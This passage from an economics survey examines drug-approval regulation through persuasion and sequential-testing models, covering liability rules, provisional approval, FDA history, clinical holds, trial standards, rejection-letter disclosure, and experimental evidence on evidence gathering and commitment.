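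Full compensation for harm works perfectly if the company also receives the full benefit of a good drug, but it usually doesn't. Suppose a good drug brings society 1 a year, of which the company gets 0.4. To make the company bear the full loss of 1 from a bad drug, the courts would have to charge it 1.4 a year, because it would also earn 0.4 from selling that drug. The company would then bear all of the losses but receive only 40% of the gains, so it would give up research too soon and withdraw the drug too readily.

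A charge of 0.8 leaves the company with 40% of both gains and losses, and it withdraws the drug at the right time. But the company still pays the full cost of research, so it does too little research and both abandons and launches drugs too early. The best charge is always below full compensation. It should be below 0.8 for a drug that looks unpromising at the start, to encourage research, and above 0.8 for a promising one, to prevent a premature launch.

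If the regulator instead orders withdrawal when belief in the drug falls to a fixed threshold, the company keeps its profits until then. This makes research more attractive than under a liability rule that leads to withdrawal at the same threshold. The company also always does some research before launch, because a drug launched at the threshold would be withdrawn immediately.

When the regulator controls both approval and withdrawal, the remaining problem is that the company chooses when to abandon research. The right response depends on how much of a good drug's benefit goes to people other than the company. If that share is small, the company tests too many unpromising drugs, so the regulator should apply the planner's thresholds for approval and withdrawal and use liability to make research less attractive. If the share is large, the company does too little research, so the regulator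 should drop liability and be lenient about both approval and withdrawal. This agrees with Henry and Ottaviani's result that the regulator should be lenient when the price is low and tough when it is high.

The result bears on a dispute in American law about whether federal approval should protect a manufacturer from lawsuits under state law. The Supreme Court ruled that it does for medical devices in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), but not for drugs in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). The model implies that protection makes sense only for products with large benefits to others, such as vaccines in a pandemic. Several governments exempted the makers of COVID-19 vaccines from liability.

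### Provisional approval as payment for a trial

In all of these models, early approval is useful because it produces information. *Conditional and Lenient Drug Approvals* (Xu, Lopomo and colleagues, 2025) instead has a regulator that lets a company sell a drug during a confirmatory trial because the income makes the trial worth running. Nobody in this model learns anything from the sales.

The regulator can also compensate the company for the cost of the trial by promising final approval on weaker results than it would otherwise accept. Both methods can harm patients, and which is less harmful depends on the drug. To compare them, suppose a drug's efficacy is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Selling to the whole market during the trial would earn the company 1. Sales after final approval would earn it 2, plus up to 1 more if early sales had made the drug better known.

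The patients' payoff per unit sold rises linearly with efficacy, from −1.5 to 1 for drug A and from −3 to 1 for drug B. The trial costs 1.2 for drug A and 0.8 for drug B. Without help, neither company would run its trial.

| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy at which the drug starts to benefit patients | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Patients' payoff if the regulator lowers the final standard | 0.30 (standard of 0.40) | 0.16 (standard of 0.60) |
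| Patients' payoff if the regulator allows early sales | 0.39 (29% of the market) | 0.04 (24% of the market) |

Early sales go to patients before anyone knows whether the drug works, so they are a bad way to pay the company for a drug that will probably do harm. Lowering the final standard adds only drugs that would narrowly miss the normal one. The regulator should therefore lower the final standard for drug B and allow early sales of drug A.

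In Xu and colleagues' full model, the regulator doesn't know what the trial costs. When prices stay high after approval, as they often do for rare diseases, the regulator's best policy is a single take-it-or-leave-it offer that combines a share of the market now with a standard for final approval. Companies with low enough costs accept. A more generous offer attracts more companies but gives more than necessary to those that would have run the trial anyway. If the regulator is sure that costs are low, it should allow early sales only if they are worthwhile in themselves, not as an incentive to run the trial.

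Xu and colleagues calibrate the model to drug-industry data. For one drug with a negative expected value, the regulator's payoff is \$187 million with neither leniency nor early sales, \$231 million with leniency alone and \$270 million with early sales alone. Adding leniency to early sales raises the payoff very little. For 79 drugs in a decade, the gain over using neither would be more than \$6 billion. They conclude that regulators should be free to grant provisional approval even to drugs with low expected efficacy, and to limit it to some groups of patients when a small market is enough to pay for the trial.

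This argument for early approval differs from the one in *Regulation with Experimentation*, and it can hold for a drug whose effects doctors can't judge from ordinary use. But it depends on the company finishing the trial. Once the drug is on sale, a company with doubts would rather delay the result, like the company in Orlov and colleagues' recall example. Both arguments also assume that the regulator will remove a drug that turns out not to work. If doctors, patients or the company can make removal too difficult, provisional approval is in effect final, and the regulator should ask for the stronger evidence in the first row of the table on learning from use.

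## Do real approvals and laboratory experiments fit the models?

American drug regulators have gained power in stages since the early twentieth century. Henry and Ottaviani match these stages to their three regimes: informer authority after 1905, no commitment after 1938 and evaluator commitment after 1962. The regimes reflect who gained power at each stage, but the real rules differ from them in ways that affect the models' results.

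### Three periods of American regulation

After 1905, a company could bring a drug to market whenever it liked, and doctors and patients decided whether to use it. The American Medical Association's council screened the evidence but couldn't demand more. A federal law of 1906 penalized companies that adulterated or mislabeled their medicines. A company chose when to stop its research, as under informer authority. But informer authority also assumes a single receiver who makes one irreversible decision. In reality, thousands of doctors decided separately, and each could wait for more evidence or stop prescribing a drug that disappointed.

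In the 1930s, a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a toxic solvent, killed about 106 people. Congress responded with the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to submit safety data to the FDA before selling a drug. The FDA gradually gained the power to ask for more data, as the receiver can in the no-commitment regime. But the law covered only safety, and an application took effect automatically if the FDA didn't object in time. In the no-commitment regime, by contrast, the receiver can withhold approval simply by waiting, which is why the regime discourages so much research.

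Thalidomide then caused thousands of severe birth defects in Europe and Canada. In 1962, Congress passed amendments that required companies to prove their drugs worked and let the FDA set standards for every stage of testing. Henry and Ottaviani interpret this as evaluator commitment because the FDA can define an acceptable margin of error before research starts.

Sam Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that companies introduced less than half as many new drugs a year after 1962 as before. Taken literally, Henry and Ottaviani's model implies that a move from no commitment to evaluator commitment should have had the opposite effect, because a receiver that can commit sets a more lenient threshold and companies then abandon fewer drugs. The drop fits the model better if the earlier system was closer to informer authority on effectiveness, since the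 1938 law didn't require companies to prove that a drug worked. Other countries also saw fewer new drugs in those years, so the law may not explain the whole decline.

The FDA's commitment is also weaker than the model's. Its 2026 draft guidance for companies, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products*, does not bind the agency, whose final judgment depends on its review of the application. The FDA comes closest to a binding promise in a special protocol assessment, where it agrees in writing to a trial's design and analysis before the trial begins. It can withdraw only for limited reasons, such as a new safety concern, but the agreement commits it only to accepting the design and does not guarantee approval of the drug. Today's system therefore lies somewhere between no commitment and evaluator commitment. How close it is to evaluator commitment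 depends largely on whether, as McClellan suggests, the FDA keeps its word to protect its reputation.

### Trials on hold

Henry and Ottaviani's example of a regulator blocking unpromising research is the clinical hold, an order that delays a proposed trial or suspends one under way. A company may start testing a drug on people 30 days after applying unless the FDA imposes a hold. Henry and Ottaviani cite a hold rate of 8.9% for 2013, or about 125 holds.

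Newer counts are higher, but they include holds on trials that had already started. Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023) reports that the FDA's drug center imposed 380 holds in fiscal 2022, up from 198 in 2012. Of the 380, 259 stopped all the trials under an application and 121 stopped only some. The center received 1,865 new applications in calendar 2022, according to FDA's *CDER Drug and Non-Biosimilar Biologic IND Receipts Calendar Year 2022*. The holds equal 20% of that number, but the 8.9% covers only new applications, so comparing the two doesn't show that the hold rate has doubled since 2013. Awesome Capital (2024), a blog, describes a more comparable FDA analysis of cancer drugs. The FDA put 75 of 956 products with applications from 2014 to 2017 on hold, or about 8%.

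The reasons for holds fit the model less well than their frequency. In the model, a regulator blocks a trial because the drug is unlikely to work, but the cancer holds usually concerned safety, dosing or which patients could take part. Missing data on the product's stability or purity is another common reason, according to *Enhancing Early-Stage Drug Development in the United States* (2026), a Reagan-Udall Foundation report from a meeting that a biotechnology trade group funded. Companies can often fix such problems, which may explain why about half of the trials put on hold in 2013 later went ahead. A former FDA official told Pink Sheet that the agency used to leave questions about efficacy until the last phase of trials but now raises them earlier. If so, the reasons for holds may be moving closer to the model.

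Companies stop far more drugs than holds do. The Reagan-Udall Foundation reports that from 2014 to 2021, 63% of drugs advanced from the first phase of trials to the second, 31% from the second to the third, and 58% from the third to an application for approval. Together, these rates imply that companies apply for approval of about 11 of every 100 drugs that enter trials. Of the applications filed in fiscal 2024, the FDA approved 76% of priority ones and 68% of standard ones at the first review. At those rates, it would approve about 8 of the 11 at that stage.

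This supports the models' emphasis on the company's decision to quit. But the figures can't show how many of the 89 abandoned drugs would have helped patients, and the comparison between regimes depends on that number.

### One trial or two

For decades, the FDA normally expected two successful trials before it approved a drug. Since 1997, the law has also allowed approval based on one trial with confirmatory evidence. In February 2026, the FDA announced that the one-trial standard would be its default for new drugs (Gibson Dunn, *One and Done*, 2026). Draft guidance followed in June, and companies could comment on it until September 22 (Goodwin, *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness*, 2026).

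Confirmatory evidence can come from trials of the same drug in a closely related disease or from trials of similar drugs. If a company has neither, the FDA expects the single trial to be highly persuasive, and early-phase data may then be enough to support it.

The usual test lets an ineffective drug pass 2.5% of the time. The FDA warns that this may be too lenient for a single trial if the drug seemed unlikely to work before the trial. The table shows why, assuming an effective drug passes each trial 90% of the time and leaving out the confirmatory evidence.

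| Prior belief that the drug works | Test | Ineffective drugs among those that pass | Effective drugs that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | One trial at 2.5% | 6% | 10% |
| 0.30 | Two trials at 2.5% | 0.2% | 19% |
| 0.05 | One trial at 2.5% | 35% | 10% |
| 0.05 | Two trials at 2.5% | 1% | 19% |
| 0.05 | One larger trial at 0.3% | 6% | 10% |

For the drug with a prior of 0.05, a single trial at the stricter level brings the error rate back to 6%. It needs about 55% more patients than an ordinary trial, while adding a second trial would double the number. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, cheaper research also makes companies less likely to give up on good drugs.

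The FDA links its test to the prior, so it behaves more like the Bayesian receiver of persuasion theory than like a regulator with one fixed test. But this doesn't show whether it acts under evaluator commitment. In the drug example, the receiver's best announced thresholds for priors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 were 0.64, 0.72 and 0.78. To reach them, new evidence has to multiply the odds that the drug is good by about 7, 6 and 5. A receiver that approved every drug at 0.72 would require factors of about 10, 6 and 4. Both receivers ask for more evidence when the prior is low, but the committed one adjusts its demands less. The guidance doesn't give the numbers needed to tell which of the two the FDA resembles.

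The move to one trial may also affect which companies apply. Suppose approval is worth \$1 billion and a trial costs \$15 million. A company that knows its drug is useless can expect to gain \$10 million from a single trial at the 2.5% level. If it had to pass two trials, it would expect to lose almost \$15 million, because its chance of passing both is only 1 in 1,600. For very profitable drugs, much of the deterrent to bad applications therefore came from the second trial. Under the new default, it has to come from the confirmatory evidence and the stricter tests for unlikely drugs.

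The FDA accepts more uncertainty for severe diseases without good treatments, and it may allow a more lenient test. Two reasons for this follow from the models. First, a good drug benefits these patients more. If its payoff to patients is 3 instead of 1, and the payoff from a bad drug is still −1, the myopic cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Second, if the disease is rare, the company may earn so little from a drug that a strict threshold would stop its research. The FDA relies mainly on the first reason, weighing the risk of approving an ineffective drug against that of rejecting or delaying an effective one.

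### Early approval and faster reviews

Since 1992, the FDA has also granted accelerated approval to some drugs for serious diseases based on their effect on a substitute measure, such as tumor size, that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The company normally has to confirm the benefit in a later trial. Under the draft guidance, the company still needs substantial evidence for accelerated approval, but that evidence concerns the substitute measure.

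Accelerated approval resembles the models of provisional approval, which assume that the company finishes the later trial and that the regulator can remove a drug that fails. In practice, removal can take years. The FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, in 2011. The confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. A law passed in 2022 lets the FDA require that the confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, which makes it harder for a company to delay the trial. The law also gives the FDA a quicker procedure for withdrawing approval.

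The FDA's fast track has little in common with the one in McClellan's model except the name. In the model, a company that is privately confident in its drug accepts a low initial approval threshold and faces a higher one after bad results. The FDA gives fast-track status to drugs for serious conditions that could meet an unmet need. Their makers can meet the agency more often and submit an application in parts, but neither benefit lowers the standard of evidence or carries a penalty for bad results.

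Another program, the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, is meant to make review even quicker. The FDA gave a voucher to the company Disc for its rare-disease drug bitopertin in October 2025 and rejected the drug in February 2026. In models with discounting, a quicker review makes approval worth more to the company. But it doesn't shorten the years of research before the application.

### Why applications fail

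In Henry and Ottaviani's three regimes, the receiver never rejects an application in equilibrium. Both sides see the same evidence and the company knows the threshold, so it applies only when approval is certain. In practice, according to Pink Sheet's *Podium Finish*, rejections averaged 16% of the FDA's decisions on novel drugs in the first half of the past decade and 23% in the second half.

The FDA rejects some applications because it objects to how the company makes the drug, however strong the trial results are. Other rejections suggest that companies don't know exactly where the threshold is, or disagree with the FDA about what their results mean. In Carpenter and Ting's model, rejections occur because the company knows more than the regulator, and the regulator has to turn down some applications to deter weak ones. The rise in rejections doesn't show which explanation is right, because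 a stricter FDA, a less predictable FDA, or a larger number of weak applications would each produce it.

The FDA rejects applications in complete response letters, which list the problems and may suggest how to fix them. The company can then do more research and apply again, as in the no-commitment regime. For a long time, only the company saw the letter. The FDA cites a 2015 analysis by its own researchers, who found that companies' public announcements left out 85% of its concerns about safety and efficacy. When the agency had asked for a new trial, companies failed to mention the request about 40% of the time.

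Companies disclose just as little when the FDA refuses even to review an application. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* reports that the FDA refused to review 98 of 2,475 applications. Companies received 103 refusal letters and made at least one of the reasons public for only 11 of them.

Here companies hide the FDA's reasons from outsiders, whereas in the models of selective disclosure the sender hides evidence from the receiver. The FDA, which is the receiver, still knows everything in the application. But investors can't judge whether a rejected drug deserves more money, and other companies can't learn what the FDA expects.

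In July 2025, the FDA published more than 200 rejection letters for drugs it had since approved. In September it added 89 more, the first batch to cover pending and withdrawn applications (Wicks and Butler, *Radical Transparency, Act II*, 2025). The agency promised to release new letters promptly but stopped releasing them in April 2026, after a law firm challenged the policy on behalf of an unnamed company. It released another 14 in July and has proposed a rule to strengthen the policy's legal basis (Fierce Biotech, *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters*, 2026).

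According to the models, publishing the letters should bring the system closer to evaluator commitment, because companies can see what the FDA has required in similar cases and will notice if it changes its mind. Companies that understand the threshold better should also submit fewer applications that fail. It is too early to tell whether this is happening. A researcher quoted in BioSpace's *FDA's CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* (2026) thought companies were revealing more about their rejections but had seen no formal analysis.

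### What the regulator sees during a trial

The FDA usually sees less during a trial than the receiver in Henry and Ottaviani's model, who sees each result as it arrives. Hospitals send their data to the company, which analyses and later submits them. The FDA also wants interim results to stay confidential, because they could influence how patients and doctors behave.

An ordinary trial is therefore closer to the policy of saying nothing for a year and then handing over the full record. In the earlier example with a one-year deadline, this policy gave the receiver a payoff of 5 per 100 drugs. The payoff was zero when the company published every result and applied as soon as the belief reached 0.5. Keeping interim results confidential prevents bias and also protects the receiver from a company that would stop at the first favorable moment.

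In April 2026, the FDA announced that AstraZeneca and Amgen would each report safety signals and results from a cancer trial to the agency in real time. The agency and each company agreed in advance on the criteria for reporting. Both trials are early-phase, so the change may mainly shorten the wait before the next phase. But the FDA eventually aims to run trials of all phases this way. If it then let companies use the incoming results to choose when to apply for approval, it could lose some of the protection of a fixed end date.

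### What p-values reveal about quitting

The models predict that companies continue with drugs that do well in early trials and drop the rest. Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020) tested this in *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results across phases*. They collected the p-values that researchers reported to ClinicalTrials.gov, the American trial registry, for the main outcomes of phase II and III drug trials.

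A larger share of the results was significant in phase III than in phase II. Manipulation could explain this, but so can companies' decisions to stop testing drugs that do poorly in phase II. Suppose 30 of 100 drugs are good, a trial gives the right answer 80% of the time, and companies report every result accurately. In phase II, 38 drugs get a favorable result, 24 of them good. If companies test only those 38 again, 58% succeed in phase III, compared with 38% in phase II.

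Adda and colleagues linked trials of the same drug across phases and found that favorable early results did make continuation more likely. This explained almost all of the excess of significant results in phase III for large companies, but only part of it for small ones. Small companies' phase III results also showed a jump in frequency at the 5% significance threshold, which the researchers did not find when they pooled all trials.

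The study gives good evidence that companies abandon drugs in response to results, but it can't measure the abandonment threshold, because the registry doesn't record what companies believed or what they expected to earn. The unexplained results of small companies are also ambiguous, because these companies may have hidden or adjusted unfavorable results, or used private information about their drugs to decide which to continue. A jump exactly at the threshold for statistical significance is harder to explain by private information alone.

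### Testing a significance level against costs

Chen and colleagues used public data on cancer drugs, heart drugs and vaccines to find that the 5% level suits drugs with median revenue. A company whose drug is no better than existing ones breaks even at their critical level, which is roughly the company's cost divided by its revenue from approval.

For a heart drug, Chen and colleagues use a median fixed cost of \$141 million and a median revenue of about \$3.6 billion. Each patient in a trial costs about \$130,000. If the smallest permitted trial has 300 patients, the total cost is about \$180 million, or 5% of revenue. A cancer drug has a median fixed cost of about \$650 million, so its revenue must be almost \$14 billion for the level to be 5%. The median cancer drug earns only \$1.6 billion in its first four years, and for its lifetime revenue they rely on rough estimates of \$10 billion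 to \$15 billion.

The result depends on which costs are counted. The fixed cost includes research and development, some of which the company has already paid for when it decides whether to run the trial. If it has already spent half of the heart drug's fixed cost, the critical level for the remaining decision falls to about 3%. A company that has spent more has even less to lose by testing a bad drug in the hope of approval.

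Companies also faced a stricter standard than the 5% level. Chen and colleagues note that the FDA typically required two successful trials, or one at a much stricter level, but they simplify this to a single test. An ineffective drug would pass two ordinary trials far less than 5% of the time. By the logic of their model, the FDA's real standard was therefore much too strict for a drug with median revenue, unless the second trial raised costs enough to justify it.

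The comparison also uses no data on companies' decisions to run trials or on the quality of their drugs. It shows that 5% is a plausible level under certain assumptions, but not that the FDA chose it for this reason or that it deters anyone. Chen and colleagues themselves suggest that companies may set their prices and trial sizes to be profitable under the existing rule, in which case the rule would determine the revenues rather than the reverse.

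### Approval times and errors

Data on when drugs win approval could help distinguish between the models. In McClellan's model, late approvals are more often mistakes because the threshold has fallen. In the 2004 draft of their theory, Carpenter and Ting find that the average quality of approved products stays constant over time. The regulator in their equilibrium can't keep out products just below its standard, so the applications it approves only just meet that standard on average, whether they come early or late. Large firms get more bad approvals after short research, and small firms get more after long research.

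To test these predictions, researchers have to know which approved drugs were bad. Safety withdrawals and new warnings are possible measures, but doctors discover problems sooner in widely used drugs, and large companies' drugs may be more widely used. Good drugs that companies never submitted are even harder to identify. Researchers can therefore learn something about false positives from approved drugs, but very little about false negatives.

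Time is also hard to measure. The models concern the years of research before an application, while the easiest records to obtain cover the FDA's review after it. Carpenter and Ting note that review times are hard to interpret too. In Carpenter's earlier work, an agency that weighs the value of more information against the political cost of delay reviews large companies' products more quickly, even if those companies have no improper influence over it. Quicker approval for large companies is therefore not proof of favoritism or of better drugs.

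### How people gather evidence in the laboratory

A laboratory experiment avoids many of these problems because the researchers set the costs, the payoffs and the true state. Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey (2012, *Information gatekeepers*) studied two people with opposite interests who could each pay for public evidence before a decision maker acted. In theory, each should stop buying evidence at a threshold that depends on both players' costs. If evidence becomes more expensive for one player, that player should collect less and the rival more.

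Participants responded to costs in the predicted direction, and only about 15% of their decisions were mistakes according to the theory. They bought more evidence 39% of the time when they should have stopped, but stopped only 8% of the time when they should have continued. They became gradually less likely to buy evidence around the predicted threshold, rather than switching sharply from buying to stopping. They showed little sign of learning over the 40 rounds.

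If drug companies also persisted too long with unpromising projects, they would abandon fewer good drugs than Henry and Ottaviani's model predicts, and a receiver would have less reason to be lenient. But the 39% may not apply to companies, which spend millions of dollars on such decisions and have specialists to advise them. The experiment also supports the model only indirectly. People in it adjusted their research to costs and to a rival's incentives, but there was no receiver who chose an approval threshold.

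Reshidi, Lizzeri and colleagues (2021), in *Individual and Collective Information Acquisition*, tested Wald's problem, in which the same people gather the evidence and make the decision. Participants' thresholds changed over time, although Wald's model has them stay constant, and later decisions were less accurate than earlier ones. Groups that decided by majority were especially hasty and inaccurate. Participants were still better off collecting evidence step by step than choosing the amount in advance, particularly when groups had to be unanimous.

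These results complicate any test of McClellan's theory with approval data, because the participants accepted weaker evidence as time went on even though they had no company to encourage. A regulator whose late approvals turn out worse might be following the optimal falling threshold, or its staff might be getting impatient. The two explanations differ in what triggers the change, since McClellan's threshold falls only when the evidence reaches a new low, while an impatient regulator would lower its standard even for a drug whose results had never been bad.

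### How people respond to commitment

The one-shot theory depends on the sender's power to commit to an experiment. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) varied this power in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*. In their experiment, a ball is red with probability 1/3 and otherwise blue. The receiver earns money for guessing the color correctly, and the sender earns money whenever the receiver guesses red. The sender first chooses a plan for what to report about each color. The plan is binding with a probability that the experimenters set. Otherwise, the sender can change the report after learning the color.

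In one version of the game the sender could lie, and in the other the sender could stay silent but couldn't report a false color, much like a company that can withhold a result but not falsify it.

With full commitment, whether the sender can lie should make no difference. The sender's best plan leads the receiver to guess red 2/3 of the time, as in the one-shot theory. A sender who can't lie achieves this by revealing a blue ball half the time and otherwise staying silent, so that after silence the ball is equally likely to be red or blue. Without commitment, the receiver should ignore the report if the sender can lie. If the sender can't lie, the receiver should treat silence as a sign of blue, so the sender ends up revealing everything. More commitment should therefore increase the information that reaches the receiver when the sender can lie and reduce it when the sender can't.

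Participants' behavior shifted in both of these directions, which strongly supports the theory because a general tendency toward honesty or suspicion couldn't explain both changes. But some senders paid too little attention to whether their plan was binding. They revealed too much when they couldn't lie and too little when they could, so the receiver learned more under the rule against lying even where the theory predicts no difference.

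In theory, a drug company with full commitment could exploit the receiver just as effectively whether or not it could falsify data. In the laboratory, some senders failed to use their commitment power when they couldn't lie. This suggests that rules against falsifying data protect the receiver more than the theory implies, though companies with experienced advisers might use that power better than the participants did.

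In Che and colleagues' model, the receiver can walk away during the research, but none of these three experiments allows this. The model would be difficult to test even in a laboratory. When listening costs are low, it allows almost any approval threshold above the myopic cutoff, so observing a particular threshold would neither confirm nor refute it. A better test would vary whether the receiver can see that the sender has run out of evidence. If the receiver can't see this, persuasion should fail, even when the chance of running out is small.
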